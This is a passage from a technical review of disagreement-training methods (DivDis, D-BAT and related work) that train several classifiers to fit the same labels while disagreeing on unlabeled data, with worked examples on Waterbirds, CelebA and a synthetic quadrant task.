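# Training several classifiers to fit the same labels and disagree on unlabeled data: DivDis, D-BAT and their successors

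## Training data that several rules fit equally well

Disagreement training is a family of methods for labeled data that more than one rule can explain. The user trains several classifiers to reproduce the known labels, with an extra loss term that pushes them to give different answers on a second, unlabeled set of inputs. One of the classifiers may then learn the rule the user intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several output layers ("heads") together on one shared network. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another.

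Lee and colleagues use cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animals gets every photograph right, and so does one that uses only the background. More photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the two classifiers, but a photograph of a cow in a desert would. The first classifier would label it "cow" and the second "camel", so a person could show which rule was intended by labeling that one picture.

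The same thing happens with data that nobody designed to be ambiguous. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and score well, but then do worse on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

The labeled photographs in this example are the *source data*. The unlabeled inputs on which the classifiers should disagree are the *target data*, which help only if they include some desert cows. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the source data but not where people will use the classifier. When it predicts every source label, as here, the correlation is *complete*. If the source data included a few desert cows, the correlation would be *incomplete*, and the labels would provide some evidence against the background rule.

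### The set of rules that fit

Lee and colleagues give the ambiguity a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions a network can represent, and let $L_p(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$ on the distribution $p$ that produced the source data. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it. Any two members give almost the same predictions on source inputs, including held-out ones, so an ordinary validation set cannot choose between them.

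The set of functions that fit the training data is usually infinite, so nobody can list its members. Lee and colleagues reduce it by treating two functions as the same if they give the same label to every input in a finite set of unlabeled target data. With $n$ unlabeled inputs and two classes, at most $2^n$ distinct patterns of labels remain, and functions can be compared by their lists of predictions. However, rules that never differ on the target data merge into one. If the unlabeled photographs contain no desert cows and no camels on grass, the method cannot distinguish the animal rule from the background rule.

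A small synthetic task illustrates the reduction and reappears in most of the theory. Inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in the square from $-1$ to $1$ on each axis. The source data cover only two of the four quadrants, with class 0 in the upper left and class 1 in the lower right. Target points cover the whole square. The intended rule is "class 1 if $x_1 > 0$", which has a vertical boundary, but "class 1 if $x_2 < 0$", which has a horizontal boundary, fits the source labels equally well. So does every straight line through the origin between the two, including the diagonal. These lines form a continuum of rules, but $m$ target points in the two unlabeled quadrants leave at most $m + 1$ patterns to compare, because the line passes each of those points exactly once as it turns from horizontal to vertical.

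A large neural network is much more flexible than a straight line. It can produce nearly any pattern of answers on the target data while still fitting the source labels, so having a finite set doesn't by itself make the search easy.

How far apart two candidate rules lie on the target data matters a great deal later. The *mix rate* is the share of target inputs on which they give different labels:

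$$m = P_{x \sim \text{target}}\left[ h_{\text{spurious}}(x) \neq h_{\text{intended}}(x) \right].$$

In the quadrant task with points spread evenly, the horizontal and vertical rules differ on half of the square, so the mix rate $m$ is 0.5. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, instead use the spurious ratio, which is one minus the mix rate. At a spurious ratio of 1, the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, and at 0 the spurious rule is always wrong.

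All of this assumes that the intended rule is in the near-optimal set. Pagliardini and colleagues explicitly assume that some function is optimal on both the source and the target data. This may not hold. For example, blue sky may identify birds in the training photographs more reliably than their shapes do, because shapes are often ambiguous. The intended rule then has a higher source loss than the shortcut.

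### What ordinary training picks

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ labeled examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The formula gives no reason to choose one zero-loss rule over another. In practice the optimizer and the architecture determine which rule the network learns, and they tend to produce the same kind of rule each time. Networks trained by gradient descent rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition from earlier work by Shah and colleagues, which measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy attainable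 from that feature. A feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one that needs five. In extreme cases, a network uses only the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicts the labels equally well or better.

A preference for simple rules is one of the usual explanations of why neural networks generalize. It causes problems when a shortcut is simpler than the task. Teney and colleagues argue that this becomes more likely as tasks get harder, because more shortcuts are then simpler than the task.

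### Waterbirds, CelebA and the paired images

Waterbirds is the standard test for this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind of bird evenly between water and forest backgrounds.

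Label and spurious feature together define four groups. The same authors also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the sizes of all the groups:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
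| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

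(Anyone checking the Waterbirds counts elsewhere should be careful. The DivDis appendix attaches 3,498 to waterbirds on water, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, have the same swap. The dataset's creators give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table. Some of the bird labels in the dataset itself are also wrong, as LaBonte and colleagues note.)

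A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right but every image in two of the four groups wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, by ERM until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. On the test set, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. That average weights the groups by their shares of the training set, which raises it. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

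A network can fit all 240 exceptions in the Waterbirds training set and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large networks use the spurious feature for the majority and memorize the few examples that contradict it. When they trained increasingly wide networks on CelebA, giving the rare groups extra weight in the loss, average test error fell, but worst-group test error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for networks wide enough to reach zero training error. So even when the correlation is incomplete, a network with enough capacity to memorize the exceptions can fit the training set perfectly while relying on the spurious feature.

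CelebA poses a different problem from Waterbirds, though people usually mention them together. Gender alone is a poor predictor of blond hair. Most of the women in the training set aren't blond, and guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right only 55% of the time. The benchmark is hard because blond men make up under 1% of the training images.

To get a complete correlation, Lee and colleagues deleted the minority groups from the source data and marked the altered datasets with the suffix -CC. Waterbirds-CC keeps only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, 4,555 images, and uses the original validation set, without its labels, as target data. Half of those target images contradict the background rule, so the mix rate is about 0.5. CelebA-CC is not the hair-and-gender task at all but four new ones, each with a label attribute and a spurious attribute:

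- mouth slightly open, with wearing lipstick
- attractive, with smiling
- wavy hair, with high cheekbones
- heavy makeup, with big lips

Results on CelebA and CelebA-CC are therefore not comparable. Lee and colleagues also made a text version, MultiNLI-CC, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never".

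Paired images give the experimenter more control. Each input in the MNIST-CIFAR task is a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection beside a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the source data a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 always with a truck. The intended rule goes by the vehicle, and the digit is the far easier feature. A sister task replaces the photograph with a picture of a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST. By changing how often zeros appear with cars in the target data, an experimenter can set the mix rate to any value. Benoit and colleagues vary it on CelebA-CC as well, but with found photographs an experimenter can only select from the combinations that the collection already contains. (Lee and colleagues also vary what they call a "mix ratio" on this task, but theirs describes the source data: 0 means complete correlation and 1 means that the source data look like the target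 data.)

### Why more random seeds do not help

The simplest way to get several classifiers is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Such an ensemble is often more accurate, and one might hope that some members would rely on the animal and others on the background.

Lee and colleagues tested this hope on a version of the quadrant task with three inputs instead of two. They trained sets of two, three and five functions, once independently and once with DivDis. For each function, they computed the correlation between its output and each input, scaled the three correlations to sum to one, and plotted them as a point in a triangle. A function that depends on a single input appears at a corner, and one that uses all three equally appears in the middle.

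The independently trained functions used a roughly equal mix of all three features, while the DivDis functions spread out much closer to the corners of the plot. The plot shows only a handful of functions on synthetic data, so I would use it only as evidence for the mechanism, which is clear enough. In independent training, a new seed changes the starting point, but training then leads back to much the same mix of features.

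This kind of mixture doesn't help with a picture of a cow in a desert. If every classifier weighs shape and ground in about the same proportions, they all give the same answer, and their predictions don't show that the picture is ambiguous.

When one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, all the ensemble members rely on it alone. Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks from different seeds on images assembled from four pictures, one of them a handwritten digit, and all 32 used only the digit. On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary two-member ensemble had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

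### Pushing gradients apart

Teney and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2021, and it needs no unlabeled data. They train many small classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in parallel, usually on top of one shared feature extractor that turns an image into a vector $h$. For each pair, at each training point, they compute

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h),$$

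where $g^{\star}$ is the score of the class that the classifier ranks first. The gradient records which parts of the input would change that score, so it indicates which features the classifier uses. The training loss is the usual classification loss of every classifier plus $\lambda$ times the sum of all the $\delta_{ij}$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

Why should this change predictions on new inputs? Near a training point $h^{\text{tr}}$, a first-order approximation gives

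$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

The classification loss makes the first term nearly the same for every classifier. The penalty makes the second term differ, so the classifiers' predictions differ more as inputs get farther from the training data. Comparing weights or internal activations would not achieve this, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order.

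The quadrant task is an ideal case for the penalty. Any straight-line rule that fits the source labels has a class-1 score that rises with $x_1$, falls with $x_2$, or both, so its gradient has the form $(a, -b)$ with $a, b \ge 0$. The dot product of two such gradients is never negative, and it is zero only when one rule uses $x_1$ alone and the other uses $x_2$ alone. Making the gradients orthogonal therefore recovers exactly the two rules of interest without using any target data.

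Images have far more dimensions, which makes orthogonality easy to achieve. Two classifiers can use different pixels of the same digit, have orthogonal gradients, and still give the same label to every image they receive in practice. When Teney and colleagues trained their classifiers one after another, each new one moved to another pixel of the digit and never to a different picture. Training all of them in parallel worked much better, though Teney and colleagues offer only an intuitive explanation of why.

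On photographs the gains were modest. In one dataset, the task is to identify the activity in a picture, and the setting changes between training and test, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. With the penalty, the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Both figures rely on *oracle selection*, which means choosing the best classifier with test labels that a real user would not have. Pagliardini and colleagues also object that if the shared extractor is trained beforehand and kept fixed, no classifier built on it can use features the extractor has discarded. This objection applies to the photograph experiments but not to the four-picture experiments, where the classifiers worked directly on pixels.

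DivDis and D-BAT penalize classifiers for giving the same labels to unlabeled inputs. Using different pixels of the same digit doesn't reduce this penalty if the classifiers still label the digit the same way. Benoit and colleagues call this approach output-space diversification, and they call the gradient penalty input-space diversification. The gradient penalty applies only at the labeled points, so it doesn't determine where, or whether, the classifiers' predictions will differ. A penalty on outputs applies at the inputs where the user wants the classifiers to disagree, but the user has to supply those inputs, which must include the desert cows.

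## DivDis: heads on one network whose predictions are made independent

DivDis applies such a penalty to several heads on a single network. The shared part of the network turns each input into a list of features, and each of the $N$ heads computes label probabilities from that list. Lee and colleagues use two heads in most of their experiments. The heads are linear classifiers, so for one to classify by the animal and another by the background, the shared part has to compute features of both. Training adjusts the shared part and the heads together, so the penalty also changes which features the network extracts.

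DivDis is short for Diversify and Disambiguate, the method's two stages. The first trains the heads, and the second uses extra information, such as a few labels for target inputs, to pick one of them. The rest of this section covers the first stage.

### One training step

Each step passes two batches through the network, one of labeled source inputs and one of unlabeled target inputs. The source batch supplies an ordinary classification loss for every head $f_i$:

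$$L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{source}}\left[ \ell(f_i(x), y) \right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the correct label. This term keeps every head in the near-optimal set.

The target batch supplies the pressure to disagree. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the label that head $i$ predicts on a random target input. For each pair of heads, Lee and colleagues minimize the *mutual information* between the two predictions:

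$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\left( p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j) \right).$$

The first distribution records how often each pair of labels occurs together, such as "cow" from head 1 and "camel" from head 2. The second records how often that pair would occur if the two heads were statistically independent. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero only when they are equal. Equivalently, as *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) also explains, mutual information measures how much learning one head's prediction changes, on average, what one expects the other head to predict.

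Low mutual information alone doesn't guarantee any disagreement. Two heads that both answer "cow" for every target photograph are independent, since neither prediction gives any information about the other, and yet they always agree. A third term therefore compares each head's average prediction on the target data with a label distribution $p(y)$ that the user chooses:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left( p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y) \right).$$

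A user who expects similar class proportions in the source and target data can set $p(y)$ to the source proportions. Lee and colleagues treat this term as optional and ran some of their benchmarks both with and without it.

The complete loss is a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ was 10 in most experiments and 1,000 on the text task MultiNLI-CC. The loss treats all heads alike, so it does not determine which head learns which rule.

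### Estimating mutual information from a batch

A network outputs probabilities, not labels, and counting hard labels would leave no gradient to follow. DivDis instead multiplies the heads' probabilities for each input and averages the products. For a target batch $x_1, \dots, x_B$ and labels $k$ and $l$,

$$\hat{P}_{ij}(k, l) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} f_i(k \mid x_b)\, f_j(l \mid x_b), \qquad \hat{P}_i(k) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} f_i(k \mid x_b).$$

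The estimate of the mutual information is then

$$\hat{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{k,l} \hat{P}_{ij}(k,l) \ln \frac{\hat{P}_{ij}(k,l)}{\hat{P}_i(k)\, \hat{P}_j(l)}.$$

Suppose a target batch contains four photographs, one for each combination of animal and background. One head classifies them by the animal and the other by the background, both with 90% confidence.

| Photograph | "Cow", animal head | "Cow", background head | Product |
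|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| cow on sand | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| camel on grass | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The product of the two heads' probabilities of "cow" averages 0.25, which equals the product of their average probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5. The same equality holds for the other three label pairs, so the estimated mutual information is zero.

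If both heads instead use the background, the probability that both predict "cow" averages 0.41, as does the probability that both predict "camel", while each mixed pair averages 0.09. The mutual information rises to 0.222 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0.693 if both heads were completely confident, and zero if they gave every photograph even odds. Heads can therefore reduce this loss by becoming less certain on target inputs, without using different features. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that DivDis has no term that favors confident predictions.

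The mutual information is estimated over a whole batch, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the batch size. Pagliardini and colleagues criticize the method for this, arguing that mutual information requires all or most of the target data, whereas a loss defined separately for each input works on small batches. The problem looks mild with two classes. For two independent heads with confident, balanced predictions, the estimate would average about $1/(2B)$ nats by chance, where $B$ is the batch size, or 0.03 for a batch of 16. With 100 classes, however, the table of label pairs has 10,000 cells, too many for an ordinary batch to fill.

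(Anyone who reuses a published value of $\lambda_1$ should check how the code scales this term. Read literally, the weighted sum counts each pair of heads twice. The code in the paper's appendix counts each pair once and then averages over the whole $N \times N$ grid of heads, including the cells that it has set to zero. With two heads, the same $\lambda_1$ is therefore eight times weaker in the code than in the formula.)

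### Why the loss is lowest at disagreement on half the inputs

Take two heads, two classes and confident predictions, and let each head assign half of the target inputs to each class. If the heads agree on a share $a$ of the inputs, the two matching label pairs each have probability $a/2$ and the two mixed pairs each have $(1-a)/2$. Independence would give every pair 1/4. The mutual information is then

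$$a \ln(2a) + (1-a) \ln\bigl(2(1-a)\bigr).$$

At 75% agreement, this is $0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5$, or about 0.131. The quadrant task, with target points spread evenly over the square, provides an example of each case:

| Agreement | Mutual information (nats) | Example on the quadrant task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | two identical boundaries |
| 75% | 0.131 | horizontal and diagonal |
| 50% | 0 | horizontal and vertical |
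| 25% | 0.131 | diagonal and reversed horizontal |
| 0% | 0.693 | any boundary and its reverse |

The formula is symmetric around one half, so a head that predicts the opposite of another on every input incurs the same loss as an exact copy. With more than two classes, the same is true of any consistent relabeling of the other head's predictions. For example, if one head predicts "camel" whenever the other predicts "cow", "goat" whenever the other predicts "camel", and "cow" whenever the other predicts "goat", the two never agree, but their mutual information is as high as if they were copies.

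Lee and colleagues deliberately made the heads' predictions independent rather than opposed. They consider an "adversary" that outputs the opposite of a classifier $f$ on every target input. The two disagree completely but rely on exactly the same features, so the adversary does not help find another rule. Rewarding opposition would also cause errors whenever the target data include ordinary cows on grass. The animal rule and the background rule both label these correctly, so two heads could disagree about them only if one were wrong.

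Measuring diversity by mutual information has a drawback when the intended rule and the spurious rule give opposite predictions on every target input. Pagliardini and colleagues object that the two rules then have no diversity by this measure.

Two independent heads disagree on exactly half the target inputs only if at least one of them splits those inputs evenly between the classes. If each head assigns 80% of inputs to the same class, they disagree on just 32%. Waterbirds-CC suits the loss well because, although about 78% of its target images are landbirds, the even split of backgrounds makes the bird rule and the background rule almost exactly independent there.

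The label-distribution penalty fits the same dataset less well. About 77% of the Waterbirds-CC source images show landbirds. If the user sets $p(y)$ to the source proportions, the penalty is almost zero for the bird rule. For the background rule, which labels half of the target images "landbird", it is 0.169 nats before weighting. The penalty thus pulls the second head away from a pure background rule, so the two rules no longer minimize the full loss exactly. This may not matter to a user who wants only the bird rule.

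### What the heads learn on the quadrant task

Among straight lines through the origin that fit the source labels, only the horizontal and vertical lines disagree with each other on half of the square. Any other pair agrees more often and has positive mutual information, so the loss is lowest at the two rules of interest. On their project page, Lee and colleagues describe the loss as a repulsive force that drives two heads to opposite ends of the near-optimal set.

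Lee and colleagues tracked a two-headed network during training on this task, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both set to 10. For about the first 100 iterations, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and both heads had boundaries similar to the one ERM finds. After that, both losses fell and the boundaries moved apart until each head used a different coordinate. The better head ended with much higher target accuracy than ERM, as expected from the geometry, since the diagonal boundary labels 75% of target points correctly and the vertical one labels all of them correctly.

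Given the formulas, it makes sense that the heads first agree and then separate. An untrained head gives roughly even odds on every input, so the mutual information and its gradient both start near zero. At first only the source labels have much effect, and they push both heads the same way. Once the heads agree confidently, the mutual information is large and its gradient starts to separate them. The heads must begin with slightly different random weights, because identical heads would receive identical gradients at every step and never separate.

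(The caption of the training curves states that both losses come from source data. That is presumably a slip in the case of mutual information. On balanced source data, two heads that fit the labels agree everywhere, so their mutual information would approach 0.693 and not fall.)

Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear classifiers, 500 labeled points and 5,000 unlabeled ones. When the unlabeled points covered all four quadrants evenly, DivDis again recovered both the horizontal and the vertical rule. It did not find the vertical rule when the unlabeled points came only from the two quadrants without labeled points, where the two rules predict opposite labels.

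Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the quadrant task, more than there are rules of interest, and the boundaries fanned out over the whole range from horizontal to vertical, including the diagonal. The heads spread out rather than gathering at the two ends because the loss penalizes mutual information, which falls fastest when two nearly identical heads begin to disagree. Once a pair disagrees on 40% of inputs, further disagreement reduces it only slightly. With confident predictions, ten heads at each end would give an average mutual information of 0.328 nats over the 190 pairs, while twenty heads spaced so that each differs from the next on an equal share of the square would give 0.265.

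This experiment shows that the loss can cover a near-optimal set, but 20 heads are plenty for lines that vary in little more than their angle. Twenty heads could not cover the labelings a deep network could produce, so on photographs the method depends much more on which rules the network learns easily.

### When the intended rule fits the source data less well

In another variant, Lee and colleagues added noise to the source data along the horizontal axis. The intended vertical boundary then misclassifies some source points, while the horizontal boundary still fits them all, so ERM should favor the horizontal one. DivDis still recovered both boundaries, one with each head.

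This result is relevant to the case of the blue sky and the ambiguous bird shapes. If both heads adopted the easy rule, their mutual information would be at its maximum. Moving one head to the noisy rule raises its source loss but removes nearly all of the mutual information, so the total loss falls as long as the weighted drop in mutual information is larger than the added source loss. The noisy task is a single two-dimensional example, so it shows that this can happen but not how much noise the method tolerates on photographs. The drawback is that with a large $\lambda_1$, a head can lower the total loss by misclassifying source inputs to disagree with the other head, even if its new rule isn't sensible.

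### Computing cost

According to Lee and colleagues, one DivDis step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary training step because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Smaller batches reduce both but make the estimate of mutual information noisier.

Extra heads add few parameters and little computation compared with separate networks. On the images assembled from four pictures, Lee and colleagues used a small network that had 3,428 parameters with two heads and 3,496 with four, or 34 per additional head. Eight separate networks of the same design, as in the gradient method of Teney and colleagues, have 27,152. The number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of heads, but 20 heads and two classes still require only 190 tables of four numbers each, which take negligible computation next to a pass through an image network.

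## D-BAT: models trained in sequence to contradict their predecessors

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, uses complete networks instead of heads. The user trains a first model by ERM and freezes it. A second model is then trained from random weights to fit the same source labels while contradicting the first model on the target data. If the first model relies on the background, it labels a cow in a desert "camel", so the second can lower its loss by predicting "cow". D-BAT aims for opposite predictions rather than independent ones, as in DivDis. Pagliardini and colleagues derive this aim from a worst-case bound on the first model's error.

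### Bounding the first model's error

Let $h_1$ be the first model and $h_T$ the correct labeling of the target inputs. Let $D_T(h, h')$ be the share of target inputs that $h$ and $h'$ label differently. The user wants to know the first model's target error, $D_T(h_1, h_T)$, but has no target labels to compute it.

Let $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$ contain every function that reaches the lowest possible source loss. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function $h^{\star}$ is optimal on both the source and the target data. If "optimal" on the target data means free of errors, then

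$$D_T(h_1, h_T) = D_T(h_1, h^{\star}) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{F}^{\star}} D_T(h_1, h_2).$$

The equality holds because $h^{\star}$ and $h_T$ give the same label to every target input. The inequality holds because $h^{\star}$ is one of the functions in $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$. The right-hand side contains no target labels.

Suppose the first model has learned the horizontal rule in the quadrant task, with target points spread evenly over the square. Every function that fits the source labels agrees with this model in the two labeled quadrants, so the maximum disagreement is 0.5, which the vertical rule reaches. If the user intended the vertical rule, the bound equals the first model's true error. If the user intended the horizontal rule, the first model makes no errors, but the bound is still 0.5 because it covers every function that fits the source labels, regardless of which one the user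 intended.

Because $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$ can't be searched exhaustively, D-BAT trains $h_2$ to disagree with $h_1$ as much as possible and uses $D_T(h_1, h_2)$ as an estimate of the maximum. As long as $h_2$ fits the source data, this estimate may be too low but not too high, since training may miss the function that disagrees most. If it is too low, the true error of $h_1$ can exceed it. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, warn of the same problem in error bounds computed this way, because finding too little disagreement makes a bound look tighter than it is.

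A large network creates the opposite problem, because its flexibility pushes the maximum toward 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid this by restricting the second function to linear classifiers on the tested model's features or output scores. They also need a weaker assumption. The correct labeling doesn't have to be among the linear classifiers, as long as the gap between target and source disagreement with the tested model is at least as large for the classifier they find as for the correct labeling.

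They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. Using the features, it held for every shift and differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Using the output scores, it held for 98.9% of shifts and differed by 15 points on average. These figures exclude models trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, for which the assumption is less likely to hold. So the approach can give a cautious but informative bound if the second function is simple, but this doesn't guarantee the same for D-BAT, whose second model is a full network.

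The bound also doesn't show that the second model is accurate. With two classes, wherever the models disagree, the second is right exactly when the first is wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues hope that models spread widely over $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$ will include one close to the intended rule.

### Discrepancy in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, building on earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues, measure how far apart two distributions are by their *discrepancy*. For classification errors it is

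$$\max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| D_S(h, h') - D_T(h, h') \right|,$$

where $D_S$ is disagreement on the source data and $\mathcal{H}$ is the whole class of functions under consideration. If the discrepancy is small, any two functions that agree on the source data also agree on most of the target data. But the maximum runs over all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$, including functions that fail badly on the source labels and that no one would use.

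Pagliardini and colleagues fix one function of the pair, $h_1$, and restrict the other to $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$. When all of these functions fit the source labels perfectly, $D_S$ is zero and only the target disagreement remains. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, had already restricted the maximum to functions with low source error, and one of their examples shows how much this can matter. The inputs are numbers, the correct rule is a threshold at 0.5, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains every threshold rule in either direction. Let the source data lie evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 and the target data evenly between 0 and 1. The unrestricted discrepancy is then 0.9. Fixing one function at the correct rule lowers it to 0.45. Restricting both functions to those with a source error below 25% lowers it to zero, because their thresholds all lie inside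 the narrow source band and differ on even less of the wide target range. (The wording of the example swaps source and target, but its values fit only this reading.)

Their error bound also covers the case in which Pagliardini and colleagues' assumption fails. Let $\mathcal{H}_r$ be the functions with a source error of at most $r$, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest sum of source and target error that any single function achieves. For $r > \lambda$,

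$$\text{err}_T(h_1) \le \text{err}_S(h_1) + \max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_r} \left[ D_T(h_1, h') - D_S(h_1, h') \right] + \lambda.$$

If $h_1$ has no source error and $\lambda$ is zero, $r$ can shrink toward zero, which leaves the D-BAT bound. In the example of the birds and the blue sky, suppose the best single rule errs on 3% of source and 3% of target photographs. Then $\lambda$ is 0.06, and the second function must be allowed to err on more than 6% of source photographs. Requiring it to fit the source data perfectly could exclude the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger $r$ is safer, but it can also inflate the estimate.

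Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use a related bound to estimate a given model's target error. They compare the model with a set $P$ of "check models":

$$\text{err}_T(h_1) \le \max_{h' \in P} D_T(h_1, h') + \min_{h' \in P} \text{err}_T(h').$$

When $P = \mathcal{F}^{\star}$ and $P contains an error-free function, this is again the D-BAT bound. Chuang and colleagues use the disagreeing function for measurement, whereas D-BAT keeps it as a candidate classifier.

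(Pagliardini and colleagues trace their method to "generalized discrepancy", a term from Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*. According to Zhang and colleagues, that work also shrinks one of the two sets of functions, but uses a few labeled target examples to do so. D-BAT uses only source labels.)

### The loss for two classes

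Two changes turn the bound into something a network can minimize. D-BAT minimizes agreement instead of maximizing disagreement, and it replaces the hard requirement $h_2 \in \mathcal{F}^{\star}$ with the ordinary source loss, giving the agreement term a weight $\alpha$:

$$\min_{h_2} \; L_{\text{source}}(h_2) + \alpha\, A_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2).$$

Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities that the two models assign to class 1 on a target input. The agreement loss on that input is

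$$A = -\ln\bigl( p_1 (1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)\, p_2 \bigr).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its label at random from its own predicted probabilities. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the second model's loss is as follows:

| Second model's probability of class 1 | Probability of disagreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
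| 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

A second model that hedges by predicting 0.5 has a lower loss than one that agrees with the first, but contradicting the first can reduce the loss much further, so hedging helps less than it does in DivDis. The loss also depends on the first model's confidence. If $p_1$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so inputs on which the first model is undecided contribute no gradient to the second.

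Each training step draws source and target examples, adds the two losses and updates only the second model's weights. (The printed objective divides both sums by the same number $N$, while the algorithm samples the two datasets equally often. On Waterbirds, with 4,795 source images and 1,199 target images, the same $\alpha$ would weigh about four times as much in the algorithm as in the formula.)

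Replacing the constraint with a penalty has a price when the target data contain inputs that also occur in the source data, such as ordinary cows on grass. The hard constraint would never let the second model mislabel them. With the penalty, the source loss and the agreement loss compete at each such input. Suppose the first model labels it correctly with full confidence, and let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of source and target data there. A calculation by Marchant and colleagues then gives the second model's best probability for the correct label:

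$$\frac{p_S}{p_S + \alpha\, p_T}.$$

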